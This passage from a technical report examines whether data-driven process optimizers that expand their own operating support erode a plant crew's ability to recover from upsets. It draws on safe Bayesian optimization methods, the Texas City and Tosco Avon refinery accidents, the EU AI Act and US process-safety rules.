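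The proof rarely applies in full, even on a machine that doesn't change. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues note in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) that most practical applications replace the theoretical β with a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, usually 2 or 3. This often invalidates the guarantee, although the software may still behave cautiously. They also cite a study in which a badly chosen kernel led to violations. The quadrotor flights used a multiple of 2, which roughly limits the chance of a violation in each trial instead of over the whole series. The difference matters little over 30 flights, but it matters more for an optimizer that acts every five minutes and so makes about 105,000 moves a year.

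### Learning from runs that succeeded

Learning model predictive control, developed by Rosolia and Borrelli, builds its safe set from experience in a different way. An ordinary model predictive controller uses a model to plan several moves ahead, makes the first move, then plans again. A plan covering ten steps may end in a state from which no eleventh step is safe.

Rosolia and Borrelli's method is for tasks that a machine repeats, such as laps of a track. The controller stores every state from runs that reached the goal, and each new plan must end in one of those states. An earlier run reached the goal from that state, so there is at least one way to finish. Each successful run adds states, so this safe set also only grows, and the controller can use the added states to find better routes.

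A stored state resembles recovery evidence because it comes with a record of a successful finish. Relying on that record requires the controller to be able to repeat the stored moves and get the same result, so the plant must not change, as with SafeOpt. A stored run, like a logged hour in the historian, is also evidence only about the controller that was in use. For example, forty recoveries by software that adjusts the coolant every two seconds don't show that an operator could recover the plant.

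### TVSafeOpt lets old evidence expire

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the function is fixed. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, uses a kernel that includes time, so an old measurement is weaker evidence about the present than a recent one. The algorithm also requires L(t), the most that any margin can change between steps t and t + 1 at any setting.

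TVSafeOpt uses L(t) in two places. Before it forms the overlap, it widens the old interval at both ends:

C(k) = ( C(k−1) widened by L(t−1) at each end ) ∩ Q(k)

It then admits a setting x′ only if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

l(x) − Lx · |x − x′| − L(t) ≥ 0

The widening makes the overlap valid again, because if the true margin was inside the old interval and has moved by at most L(t−1), it must be inside the widened one. Subtracting L(t) in the second rule leaves enough margin for one more step of change. Li and colleagues used these two facts to prove that, with high probability, every setting in the safe set satisfies the limits at every step.

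In the reactor example, let one step be a month and L be 0.06 MW. Fouling actually reduces the margin by 0.05 MW a month. The plant stays at 180 °C, where engineers measure the margin every month, and nobody goes back to 186 °C. In the test, the margin was 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 MW lower at 186 °C than at 180 °C. Assume that the Gaussian process provides no more precise information about 186 °C.

| Month | Interval at 180 °C (MW) | Interval at 186 °C (MW) | Test of 186 °C from its own interval | Test of 186 °C from 180 °C | Is 186 °C in the safe set? |
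|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 | 0.20 − 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.02 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.25 | 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03 | 0.15 − 0.12 − 0.06 = −0.03 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.31 | 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03 | 0.10 − 0.12 − 0.06 = −0.08 | No |

After two steps the algorithm excludes 186 °C because it can no longer rule out a violation there, although nothing has gone wrong at that setting. If fouling has had the same effect at both settings, 186 °C still has 0.05 to 0.09 MW to spare. To get it back, the plant has to work outward again from 180 °C, which in month 2 justifies settings only up to 182 °C. SafeOpt's overlap would have permanently kept 0.15 MW as the lower bound at 186 °C.

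The safe set can also become empty, either because no safe setting is left or because the algorithm can't confirm one. TVSafeOpt then stops. In a process plant, someone, probably the crew, would still have to choose the next setpoint.

### The compressor test

Li and colleagues simulated a gas compression station with three identical compressors in parallel. The aim was to divide the flow among them using as little power as possible. Each compressor had to stay within its speed limits, above the flow at which it surges and below the flow at which it chokes (when the gas can't pass through any faster). Their total flow also had to meet a minimum tied to demand. The algorithms chose from 216,000 combinations of flows, starting from a single combination that split the initial demand equally.

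They compared TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt and with a method that replaces the curved compressor limits with straight lines.

| TVSafeOpt compared with | Violations in the safe set | Share of the true safe region covered | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 73.9% fewer | 40.0% less | 74.9% higher |
| Straight-line approximation | 97.6% fewer | 61.4% less | 208.1% higher |

Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *ECCBO*, defines regret in process optimization as the cost at the chosen setting minus the lowest cost achievable under the same conditions. Cumulative regret adds up this difference over all steps. Li and colleagues don't give their own formula, but when the best setting moves, the natural comparison is with the best setting at each moment. According to *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026), when the objective keeps drifting,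 the average regret per step generally can't fall to zero.

TVSafeOpt therefore used more power because of its caution. The effect of that caution on performance depends on how the problem changes, though. In a simpler test with a circular safe region that moved back and forth, TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret was 77.3 percent lower than SafeOpt's. SafeOpt kept treating its starting point as safe after the region had moved away from it.

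In the compressor figures, a "violation" is an unsafe setting that the algorithm would have allowed, whether or not it ever ran the compressors there. Part of SafeOpt's lower regret may come from settings outside the true limits.

More important for fouled and worn plants, degradation in this simulation affected only the compressors' power consumption. The surge, choke and speed limits moved because the required pressure rise changed, and the minimum total flow moved with demand. In a real machine, dirt and erosion can shift the surge limit itself. TVSafeOpt followed a safe region that moved with operating conditions, but another test is needed to find out whether it can follow one that shrinks through wear.

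### Whether the proof covered the test

The proof requires correct values for Lx and L(t). Li and colleagues acknowledge that such constants are hard to estimate in practice and offer a variant that doesn't need them. This variant admits every setting whose current lower bound is at least zero.

Li and colleagues describe this variant among the details of their experiments, where they list the kernel parameters for both tests but no values for Lx or L(t). The tests therefore probably used the variant, though the paper doesn't state this, and their safety theorem doesn't cover it. The results are consistent with this, because about a quarter of SafeOpt's violations remained, while under the theorem unsafe settings should almost never appear in the safe set. Wrong constants could also have caused these violations. In either case, their claim that the case study confirms safety is too strong.

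The variant may still deserve some trust, because Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that their own practical version is safe as long as the error bars contain the true values, and the same argument should work at each moment in time. But safety depends entirely on the part of the kernel that describes change over time. For the compressor limits, Li and colleagues assumed that two measurements at the same setting have a correlation of 0.61 if they are 80 steps apart (70 for the total flow). After that many steps, a single precise measurement narrows the error bar by only about a fifth. If the plant changes faster than the kernel allows for, the error bars will be too narrow, and nothing in the rule corrects them. An engineer who can't estimate the speed of change therefore still has to guess it when choosing the kernel, even though L(t) is left out.

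### Work since 2024

Stenger and colleagues describe two general ways to handle stale data. One builds time into the Gaussian process, as TVSafeOpt does. The other keeps an ordinary Gaussian process and deletes old measurements, either with a sliding window or by starting over when something seems to have changed. Their examples of methods that handle both stale data and safety include one that adapted a quadcopter's controller when it detected a change, and another that they say was tested on a simulated drive with drifting friction. TVSafeOpt isn't among these examples. Li and colleagues consider the quadcopter method a safety risk because its detector may not react reliably during a change.

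*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) contains the closest theoretical result, a proof that an algorithm can avoid every violation if no limit moves by more than δ between rounds. The paper's simplest algorithm takes the limits from the previous round, tightens them by δ and finds the best setting that remains. This is the same idea as subtracting L(t). However, the paper assumes that the algorithm is given the whole constraint function after each round, including the margins at settings it didn't try, whereas operators learn the margin only where the plant has been running.

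Two other recent papers adapt safe optimization to different kinds of change. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) applies SafeOpt to medical treatment, with scenarios where patients change suddenly or gradually. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses time to represent the influence of other machines and predicts one step ahead. Neither tests TVSafeOpt's rule on process equipment.

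Krishnamoorthy uses ordinary control loops instead of estimating the safe set. The loops hold each constrained quantity at a setpoint on the safe side of its limit, and the optimizer only chooses those setpoints. On a simulated reactor, one loop used the temperature to control the concentration of a by-product, and the optimizer could choose any setpoint from 7 percent to the limit of 8 percent. If the loops work perfectly, the plant never settles at a state that breaks a limit, even if the optimizer's model is poor. The loops also respond to fouling, because they measure the constrained quantity continuously. But the method works only for quantities that sensors can measure, which don't include the time a crew would need to recover the plant.

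### A bound on change for a crew

Applying TVSafeOpt's rule to a crew means choosing a different margin:

c(x, t) = available time − required time

L(t) would then be the most this difference can change in one step. None of the work above proposes such a bound for people, so what follows is this report's own analysis, with invented numbers.

An engineer can make a reasonable estimate of the equipment's share. In the earlier example of the fouling cooler, the time available from a 2 K deviation fell by 1.1 minutes in the first month and 1.5 minutes in the sixth. A bound of 1.5 minutes a month would have covered the whole period.

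Forgetting is harder to bound. Skill may fade quickly at first and then level off. Suppose a crew needs 10 minutes for a recovery just after practice and slows toward 16, closing 40 percent of the remaining gap each month. It slows by 2.4 minutes in the first month and by half a second in the twelfth. A constant bound has to cover the worst month, so over a year it would deduct 29 minutes when the crew had slowed by only about 6. TVSafeOpt allows L(t) to vary, so the bound could shrink as forgetting slows. But fast forgetting starts again after each practice, and operators practice at different times. The plant would need a separate bound for each crew, or one that always assumes the fastest forgetting.

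A resignation is too abrupt for a bound that assumes gradual change. In the turnover example, operators who had practiced the recovery needed 10 minutes and the others needed 17. With a clean cooler and a 2 K deviation, a practiced crew has 7.9 minutes to spare. If an unpracticed crew could take over at any shift change, L has to be at least 7 minutes per shift. The state passes the test now, because 7.9 − 7 = 0.9. One shift later, without new evidence, its lower bound is 0.9 minutes, and it fails because subtracting another 7 gives a negative margin. A bound large enough to allow for a resignation would remove nearly every state within a day. Hamoud and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a large, abrupt change may make safety impossible to guarantee.

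Managers often know about a departure in advance, so they could use a large L(t) only for the step in which somebody leaves. That would still be crude, because it would cut the margin for every state, including states that the remaining operators have recovered from without that person.

Another version of SafeOpt, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, fits turnover better because its safe set depends on a context, an outside condition that the algorithm can observe but not choose, such as a robot's battery level. A plant could treat the crew on shift as the context, since the roster shows who is there. A resignation then creates a new context instead of a sudden change in an old one. The method requires at least one known safe setting for each context, and without one it stops and asks an expert. A new crew would therefore need its own recovery evidence to start. The method would still need an L(t)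 to account for forgetting within each crew, but a much smaller one.

Contexts also work well for a cooler because it passes through roughly the same levels of fouling after every cleaning, so evidence from one cycle remains useful in the next. Crews rarely return to an earlier condition.

SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt both assume that running at a setting reveals the margin there. An hour at 186 °C reveals how much cooling the reactor has left, but not the time required for recovery, which can be measured only when a crew actually recovers the plant or a faithful simulator. Between recoveries, the interval only widens. If fouling can remove 1.5 minutes of margin a month and forgetting another 0.5, a state with 7.9 minutes to spare leaves the safe region in the third month after the last recovery, even if the optimizer has kept the plant there without an upset.

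## Is self-expanding support a hazard?

As the historian accumulates uneventful hours, the optimizer may run in more states while the crew can recover the plant from fewer. A cautious optimizer such as BCOOLER runs only in the permitted region, which is the part of the support that lies inside the envelope.

### The argument

The case against self-expanding support has five premises:

1. The optimizer may go where the record shows acceptable operation.
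2. Its own operation adds to that record.
3. The record doesn't weigh who was in control, or how long ago.
4. Human recovery depends on present equipment and present practice.
5. Nothing removes entries from the record when the equipment or the practice declines.

The permitted region can therefore grow while the recoverable region shrinks. This triggers no alarm, because alarms monitor temperatures, pressures and levels, which can all be normal in a state the crew couldn't recover from.

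Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data support running a reactor at up to 180 °C, and that an optimizer raises this ceiling by 2 °C a quarter until it reaches the envelope at 190 °C. At first the crew can recover the reactor from temperatures up to 188 °C, but fouling and lack of practice lower that limit by 1 °C a quarter. The two limits meet after eight months, at about 185 °C. If the optimizer's ceiling had stayed at 180 °C, they would have met after two years.

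The premises establish only that the regions can move apart. Both could just as well grow, if the plant added cooling or its crews practiced more. The premises leave out a link that gives the argument much of its force. Letting the optimizer run the plant can move both regions, because the optimizer collects data that widen the support while the operators get less manual practice.

### Testing the premises

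Premise 1 describes software that judges an action by how well the data cover it. An optimizer trained on a simulator, like Evonik's, does not work this way, but that does not make it safe, because it can leave the recoverable region on its first day.

Premise 2 doesn't depend on daily retraining, because the loop can run through people as well as software. Engineers, too, consult the historian when they revise a model or decide whether to widen an envelope.

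A thought experiment supports premise 3. Two plants have identical equipment and identical historian records. At midnight the second plant replaces its whole crew with operators who know this type of unit but have never run this one. Five minutes later both optimizers, which read only the historian, make the same move. If a disturbance then occurs, the first crew needs 10 minutes to recover the plant and the second needs 17. The plants have different recoverable regions despite their identical records, so no model, however good, can calculate the recoverable region from the record alone.

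If the new crew ran the plant by hand, its different valve moves would show in the data within hours. Under an optimizer, the operators make few moves, and the first clear trace of the new crew may be a failed recovery. Storing the roster with the process data would make the two records differ, but this fix is needed because ordinary process data lack the information. If the new crew were faster than the old one, the recoverable region would grow overnight, and the optimizer's ordinary process data would not show that either.

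Next, suppose an optimizer finds a new optimum and holds the plant there for a year without one manual recovery. Disturbances that need the crew probably come less than three times a year on average, because at that rate a year without any would have a probability of only 5 percent. But the year's records don't show how such a disturbance would end. The crew has also gone at least a year without performing a recovery, and its last one was from the old optimum.

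Premise 4 is hard to deny, but the speed of the decline is uncertain, especially for skill. The argument is therefore much stronger as evidence that the regions can separate than as a prediction of when they will.

In the opposite case, a storage failure erases the plant's data historian except for the last day's trends, which operators need for diagnosis. The crew and equipment stay the same. An optimizer like BCOOLER no longer has any support and has to stop, but the crew can still recover the plant from the same states as the day before. The record and the recoverable region can therefore change independently.

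Premise 5 is the least secure. TVSafeOpt lets old measurements expire, and BCOOLER's developers threw out the old controller's data, but both were responding to properties of the data or the plant, not to changes in the crew. Deleting data by age can make matters worse. A 12-month window drops a manual recovery from 14 months ago but keeps the uneventful past year. Premise 5 would be false at a plant where engineers marked entries as invalid after a change of crew, but none of the companies whose deployments appear above reports doing this.

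### How people read a lucky escape

Premise 5 would also fail if the engineers and managers who read the record discounted its old or lucky entries. Research on near-misses suggests that many people do the reverse.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations learn from obvious failures but not from near-misses, in which chance averted a failure, because managers count these as successes and feel safer afterward. In one experiment, described in a supplement, all participants saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. That group then made riskier choices. The paper distinguishes the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, so an engineer could know the failure statistics and still feel safer after a lucky escape.

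*Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes later work on hurricanes and floods, in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near-miss.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near-misses as "chance-dependent good outcomes" and examines how people respond to them in settings that include an oil rig in the path of a storm. People tend to relax if they see the event as a disaster that didn't happen, and to take precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

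This result is hopeful for plants that investigate their upsets, but it may not help with self-expanding support. People can see a storm turn away at the last minute, but when a reactor spends a quiet night outside its recoverable region, nobody senses that something almost happened, because the disturbance that would have exposed the problem never came. The experiments also used hypothetical situations unrelated to control rooms, so they can't show how strongly the bias affects engineers who have worked with a plant for years. Two refinery accidents offer evidence from real plants, though neither plant was using an optimizer that learned from data.

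### Texas City: eighteen start-ups that ended well

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were starting up a unit with a 170-foot distillation tower. They fed liquid into the tower for three hours while none came out. The tower overflowed, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

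The only level reading in the control room covered a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that span, operators had no ready way to tell how much was inside. The procedure told them to fill the tower to the middle of the span, at about 6.5 feet. Computer records of 19 start-ups since April 2000, including the last, show how often they did something else:

| What happened | Start-ups, out of 19 |
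|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the range of the level reading | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure exceeded the alarm setting of 32 psi | 14 |
| Level stayed in range and pressure stayed within the alarm limits | 1 |

BP did not treat any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigate any of them. In two of them, both since the beginning of 2003, the pressure was high enough that the relief valves probably opened and released hydrocarbon vapor.

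The operators overfilled because the level swung widely during start-ups and could damage the furnace if it fell too low. Across the 19 start-ups, the level exceeded the high-level alarm setting 65 times, for more than 50 hours in all, while the low-level alarm was active for about five hours. CSB concluded that operators knew the dangers of a low level but not those of a high one. Their experience could not have taught them the danger of a high level, because it had never led to disaster in these start-ups.

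Eighteen good start-ups do not rule out a high risk of disaster. If each start-up had a 15 percent chance of disaster, a plant would still get through all 18 about 5 percent of the time.

A table of levels and pressures from the successful start-ups would also not show how the board operator's workload had changed. In 2001 the refinery gave the operator at this control board a third unit to watch, so the earliest start-ups took place under a lighter load. By the day of the accident, the board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days running.

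BP had a program for reporting when a unit left its operating envelope. But nobody had activated the reporting feature, and the envelope had no upper limit for the liquid level in the tower. Engineers and supervisors told investigators that they were unaware of the deviations, although the data were available to them.

### Tosco Avon: a limit raised on the plant's own experience

People at another refinery, Tosco's Avon plant in Martinez, California, raised a written limit because the plant had run acceptably beyond it (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 1998). This comes closer to self-expanding support. The plant's hydrocracker broke heavy oil into lighter products by reacting it with hydrogen over a series of catalyst beds. The reaction releases heat, and a hot spot in one bed can speed up the reaction there and spread to the next.

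Unocal, which had licensed the process, recommended a temperature rise of at most 30 °F across a bed. In a March 1990 procedure, Tosco stated that the refinery's own experience had shown 40 °F to be well within safety limits. In April 1996 new guidelines allowed differences of up to 45 °F between individual points in a bed. By July, temperature differences exceeded 55 °F in two beds and were between 45 and 55 °F in five more.

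Meanwhile, Tosco installed a more reactive catalyst in January 1992 and another in the top beds in February 1996. It did not revise the written procedures for the second change. The experience behind the 40 °F limit therefore came from running the plant with less reactive catalyst. EPA found no clear basis for the higher limits.

For emergencies, the hydrocracker had a depressuring system, which quickly released the reactors' contents to a flare and so slowed the reaction. The procedures required operators to use it if any temperature exceeded 800 °F. The agency found documents on three earlier excursions:

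| Date | Highest temperature reported | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23, 1992 | Not stated | Stopped the feed and depressured | Grass fire at the flare |
| March 19, 1996 | 1,000 °F | Stopped the feed, did not depressure | Temperatures fell |
| January 19, 1997 | 998 °F | Added cold hydrogen and stopped the feed, did not depressure | Temperatures fell; feed resumed about an hour later |
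| January 21, 1997 (the accident) | Probably above 1,400 °F | Adjusted the cold hydrogen, did not depressure | Pipe ruptured; one worker died and 46 were injured |

From the operators' point of view, the prescribed response had led to a fire and lost production, while the forbidden one had worked twice, most recently two days before the accident. This record was worse than one with no information about recovery, because it contained real recoveries by people that supported the wrong response. Operators had brought the reactor back from about 1,000 °F, but with so little margin that they could not recover from a slightly different excursion. The last excursion led to the explosion about seven minutes after it began.

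Overconfidence was only part of the cause. At first the operators didn't realize that an excursion was under way, because the temperature display jumped between high, low and zero readings and they didn't know that it showed zero for anything above 1,400 °F. Managers had also acted on some warnings. After the excursion of March 1996 they reissued the temperature rules, posted them on the control board and went over them in safety meetings, but ten months later operators again chose not to depressure.

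Investigators studied both refineries because they had exploded. Other plants may have exceeded their limits just as often without an accident, and nobody has written a report about them. The two cases show that experienced staff can treat past excursions that caused no accident as proof of safety, but they don't show how often this leads to harm.

### Drift toward the boundary

The safety scientist Jens Rasmussen had described this pattern in general terms by 1997. In his account, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push the organization away from economic failure, and workers, wanting to save effort, push it away from overwork. Both pressures move it toward the limit of safe performance. Plants with several layers of protection are especially prone to this, because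 breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's account into a computer simulation in which pressure for better performance pushes an organization into "flirting with the margin." Such a simulation can show that his assumptions produce the drift he described, but not that real plants meet those assumptions.

Rasmussen compared people's everyday variations to the random motion of gas molecules. An optimizer instead calculates the cheapest permitted state and moves the plant there, possibly every few minutes, and operators save effort by leaving it on. So Rasmussen's two pressures, toward lower cost and less effort, act in the same direction, with less random variation. An optimizer can follow a written limit strictly, which is an advantage over his workers and managers. Drift then stops at the envelope, so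 the protection depends on whether people have put the envelope in the right place and keep it there.

Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice coping near it. He thought wider margins alone were not enough, because people adapt to a margin and use it up.

### Objections and replies

**Small steps let crews adapt.** Operators have always improved plants gradually. If an optimizer raises a temperature by one degree a month, each shift has weeks to get used to the new valve positions and the faster response, and someone may object before the temperature gets too high. This is much safer than the overnight jumps an optimizer can also make.

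It works only if the crew experiences the difference during a recovery, because steady operation doesn't reveal it. Small steps can also add up unnoticed. In the earlier example of the self-heating reactor, a 2 K deviation left 17.9 minutes to act. Suppose each step shortens the deviation's time constant τ by 5 percent, so that the deviation grows slightly faster. With the same cooler, the largest deviation that full cooling can reverse is proportional to τ, so it also falls by 5 percent. After the first step the available time is 9.5 × ln(11.4/2), or 16.5 minutes. That step removes 1.4 minutes, and no later step removes more. The crew has 10.0 minutes after seven steps and 9.2 after eight, so a crew that needs 10 can no longer recover the reactor, although no single step looked alarming. A crew that practiced a recovery after every second step would have seen its spare time shrinking.

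**Fixed limits also become outdated.** On this view, the main hazard is failing to update limits, and worrying about expansion distracts from it. A fixed envelope may be more dangerous than a growing one, because people trust a number that has stood for years. The Texas City accident supports this view. The refinery lowered the tower's maximum allowable pressure to 40 psi in 2003, but its safe operating limits document still listed 70 psi at the time of the accident.

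This is right, and it means that freezing an optimizer's limits isn't enough to make it safe. In the example with the two crossing lines, freezing the ceiling delayed the crossing from eight months to two years but didn't prevent it. Still, the extra 16 months matter to a plant that checks its limits once a year. Expansion also follows profit, which often means using up spare cooling, spare reflux or distance from a temperature limit, all of which the crew would need.

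**New data improve models, alarms and simulators.** After a plant has run in a new state, engineers can use the data to set alarms for that state, correct the training simulator and notice a fouling exchanger sooner. The crew then gets earlier warnings and more realistic practice, so the recoverable region may grow faster than the permitted region.

That can happen if the knowledge reaches the control room. In January 1996 Tosco installed additional temperature sensors in its reactors. By June, engineers had concluded that only the new sensors measured the hottest points. But operators could read these sensors only on panels outside, underneath the reactors, and a full set of readings took about 45 minutes. They had asked for the data in the control room, but managers refused because of the cost. On the night of the accident an operator went out to read a panel, and the explosion killed him.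 The new data had improved the engineers' understanding and the guidelines, but it had not helped the crew detect a runaway any faster.

**The best objection is that automatic trips reduce the need for human recovery.** A trip is an automatic action that puts the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. It can still work when operators have forgotten a procedure, retired or worked 29 days in a row. CSB cites an industry ranking that places procedures, which rely on people, below active safeguards such as emergency shutdown systems. The Texas City tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, warns in its summary of the Avon accident that a runaway leaves too little time for operators to respond reliably. When Tosco rebuilt the unit, it made depressuring automatic. If a trip can bring the plant to a safe state from everywhere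 in the permitted region, the crew's recoverable region is no longer the main protection against an explosion.

A trip, though, can also recover the plant only from a certain region, and that region can shrink. Engineers design a trip for particular operating states, and an expanding optimizer may move the plant outside them. The trip's valves also wear, as the one at Torrance did. An engineer at Avon knew of no test of the depressuring system since 1986. A trip can also create a new problem for the crew. Once, when the slower of Avon's two depressuring systems activated automatically, a downstream vessel lost its liquid, a pump seal failed and vapor escaped. So a good trip greatly reduces what the crew must be able to do, but someone must still look after the shut-down plant, and recovery depends less on the crew's skill and more on the condition of the equipment.

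### Does Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act apply?

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations," and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

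This rule has three conditions, and a self-retraining optimizer might fail any of them. The optimizer appears to fit the rule because its setpoints determine what the historian records, and those records become the next model's training data.

The system has to be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not refineries or chemical plants as such. To count as high-risk there, an optimizer would probably have to be a safety component of a product covered by other EU safety laws. A company could argue that software for saving steam has no safety function, but the Act's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

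The system must also keep learning in service. BCOOLER, which is retrained daily, would clearly meet this condition. A model that engineers refit once a year and install as a new version arguably wouldn't, even though the record grows in the same way.

The hardest condition to meet is that the outputs may be biased. The Act's rules on training data also mention biases that affect health and safety, so "biased" need not mean discriminatory. It could reasonably cover a model that has grown inaccurate because its data come from a few states the optimizer prefers. But the hazard examined here doesn't require an inaccurate model. An optimizer could predict every temperature correctly, choose the cheapest permitted state and record the result faithfully, and the crew might still be unable to recover the plant from there. Correcting the model's predictions wouldn't supply the missing information,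 which is about people.

A broader duty in Article 15(4) fits better. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as a means to this. If a plant's backup plan is its crew, the plant would probably have to show that the crew can carry it out. This is an interpretation, not settled law, and it applies whether or not the software keeps learning.

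### When expansion is harmful and when it is benign

Expansion does harm when the optimizer moves the plant into states from which people would have to recover it, those states leave the crew less time to act than the ones it has practiced in, and nobody has checked whether that time is enough. The danger grows faster if the optimizer also takes over the work that kept the crew in practice. It grows faster still if engineers treat months without incidents as grounds for widening the operating envelope, because the expansion then has no fixed limit.

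Some expansion is harmless even without any checks on the crew, because it moves the plant toward safer states. An optimizer might find that a reactor runs more cheaply at a lower temperature with more cooling in reserve. The crew has never seen that state, but disturbances develop more slowly there, and the usual response may work better than before. Unfamiliar states still require some care, since a distillation column or a compressor can become unstable at low load.

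Expansion into states that leave operators less time can still be harmless for either of two reasons. A trip may bring the plant to a safe state without the operators' help, provided that engineers designed it for the new operating range and have tested it in its present condition. Or the recoverable region may grow before the operating range does. Suppose the plant in the first example raises its ceiling from 180 to 182 °C only after its slowest crew has recovered the reactor from 184 °C on a faithful simulator, with time to spare. If that crew fails, the ceiling stays at 180 °C, however many hours of uneventful operation the historian has recorded. If this practice raises the temperature from which the crew can recover by 1 °C a quarter instead of letting it fall, the crew can recover the reactor from 193 °C after 15 months, when the optimizer's ceiling reaches the envelope at 190 °C.

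## When and how envelope limits should be revalidated

A drill that a crew passed in March is good evidence for a limit in April but weaker evidence by December. Revalidation checks that the envelope still lies inside the recoverable region. US chemical and refining companies must already repeat several safety checks every one to five years. None of the rules for these checks requires a company to compare the time a crew has with the time it needs, but plants could add that comparison to the checks.

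### What the US process-safety rule requires

The main US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities. In the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the current text of *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow. Operating procedures must give the steps for correcting a deviation, but the rule doesn't require employers to state how long those steps take.

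Employers must also have a team update and revalidate the process hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. This analysis is a systematic study of what could go wrong and which safeguards would stop it. Employers must certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate, and must give each operator refresher training at least every three years, or more often if necessary.

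The changes described so far can happen in much less than the five years between hazard analyses. A cooler that needs cleaning every six months goes through ten cycles in that time, and a team that checks it just after a cleaning will find plenty of spare cooling. In the earlier turnover example, nearly half of the operators who had practiced a recovery would leave before the next analysis. The analysis has to address human factors, so a good team might notice the turnover, but the rule doesn't require the team to measure anything.

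The training record comes closest to showing that operators can recover the plant, because it must name the employee, give the date and state how the employer verified that the employee understood the training. But an employee who understands a procedure may still be unable to carry it out in time.

The rule's management-of-change provisions apply before a company alters process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. The company must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and must train the affected employees before start-up. Installing an optimizer should count as a change in technology. It's less clear whether retraining the optimizer counts, because a company could argue that it approved the retraining method once and needn't approve each new set of coefficients. Moving the plant to another point inside the written limits wouldn't normally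 count as a change.

Staffing isn't on the list of changes that require a review. Equipment fouling and operators forgetting what they learned also go unreviewed, because a review begins only when someone proposes a change. Inspection is supposed to deal with equipment that wears out in service. The rule requires companies to test pressure vessels, piping, pumps, controls and emergency shutdown systems, and to correct anything outside acceptable limits. But a fouled cooler that still holds the temperature steady breaks no limit unless the company has set one for the cooler's spare capacity.

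### California's rule on organizational change

California has gone further for its refineries. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, in force since October 2017, requires a team to assess the change before a refinery cuts staff, lowers the classification of employees, changes the length of shifts, or increases someone's responsibilities by 15 percent or more. The rule covers changes lasting more than 90 days in operations, maintenance, engineering, health and safety, or emergency response. It would probably have required an assessment for a change like the one at Texas City, where the refinery gave a board operator a third unit to watch.

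Each assessment must include a human factors analysis that evaluates, among other things, staffing levels, fatigue, employees' experience and the time they need to complete tasks. Revalidation needs both that time and the time the plant allows, but the list of required topics doesn't include the second.

The rule also requires the same analysis for a "major change", which currently includes the introduction of new process equipment. Since the rule's definition of process equipment includes process control, a new optimizer arguably qualifies. A proposed amendment, which the California Department of Industrial Relations published in November 2025, would count new or altered equipment as a major change only if it led to operation outside the established safe limits. An optimizer that stays within those limits would then no longer qualify, even if it used up the crew's spare time. The proposal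 had a public hearing on January 15, 2026, and the department lists no effective date for it. The documents behind the proposal include the settlement of two lawsuits that an oil-industry association filed.

The table compares the rules on the changes that matter for recovery. Some entries are interpretations, since neither text mentions optimizers.

| Change | Federal rule | California refinery rule |
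|---|---|---|
| Company installs an optimizer | Management of change | Management of change, arguably with a human-factors analysis |
| Optimizer retrains on plant data | Depends on what the company treats as a change | Same |
| Optimizer moves the plant within the envelope | No review | No review |
| Cooler fouls or valve wears | Inspection and the five-yearly hazard analysis | Same, plus a five-yearly review of damage such as erosion and corrosion |
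| Company cuts a post on every shift | Not named | Assessment beforehand, if the cut lasts more than 90 days |
| Newcomer replaces a veteran in the same grade | Training for the newcomer, no review of limits | Same, with tests of competency |
| Skill fades | Refresher at least every three years | Same |

The most serious gap is the replacement of veteran operators. A company that loses five experienced operators in a year and hires five qualified successors hasn't reduced its staff, so neither rule requires it to reconsider the optimizer's limits. Both rules exempt a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the old one's specification, from management of change. Companies in effect treat a qualified newcomer the same way, although the newcomer may need 17 minutes for a recovery that took the veteran 10.

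### Operating windows and overdue maintenance

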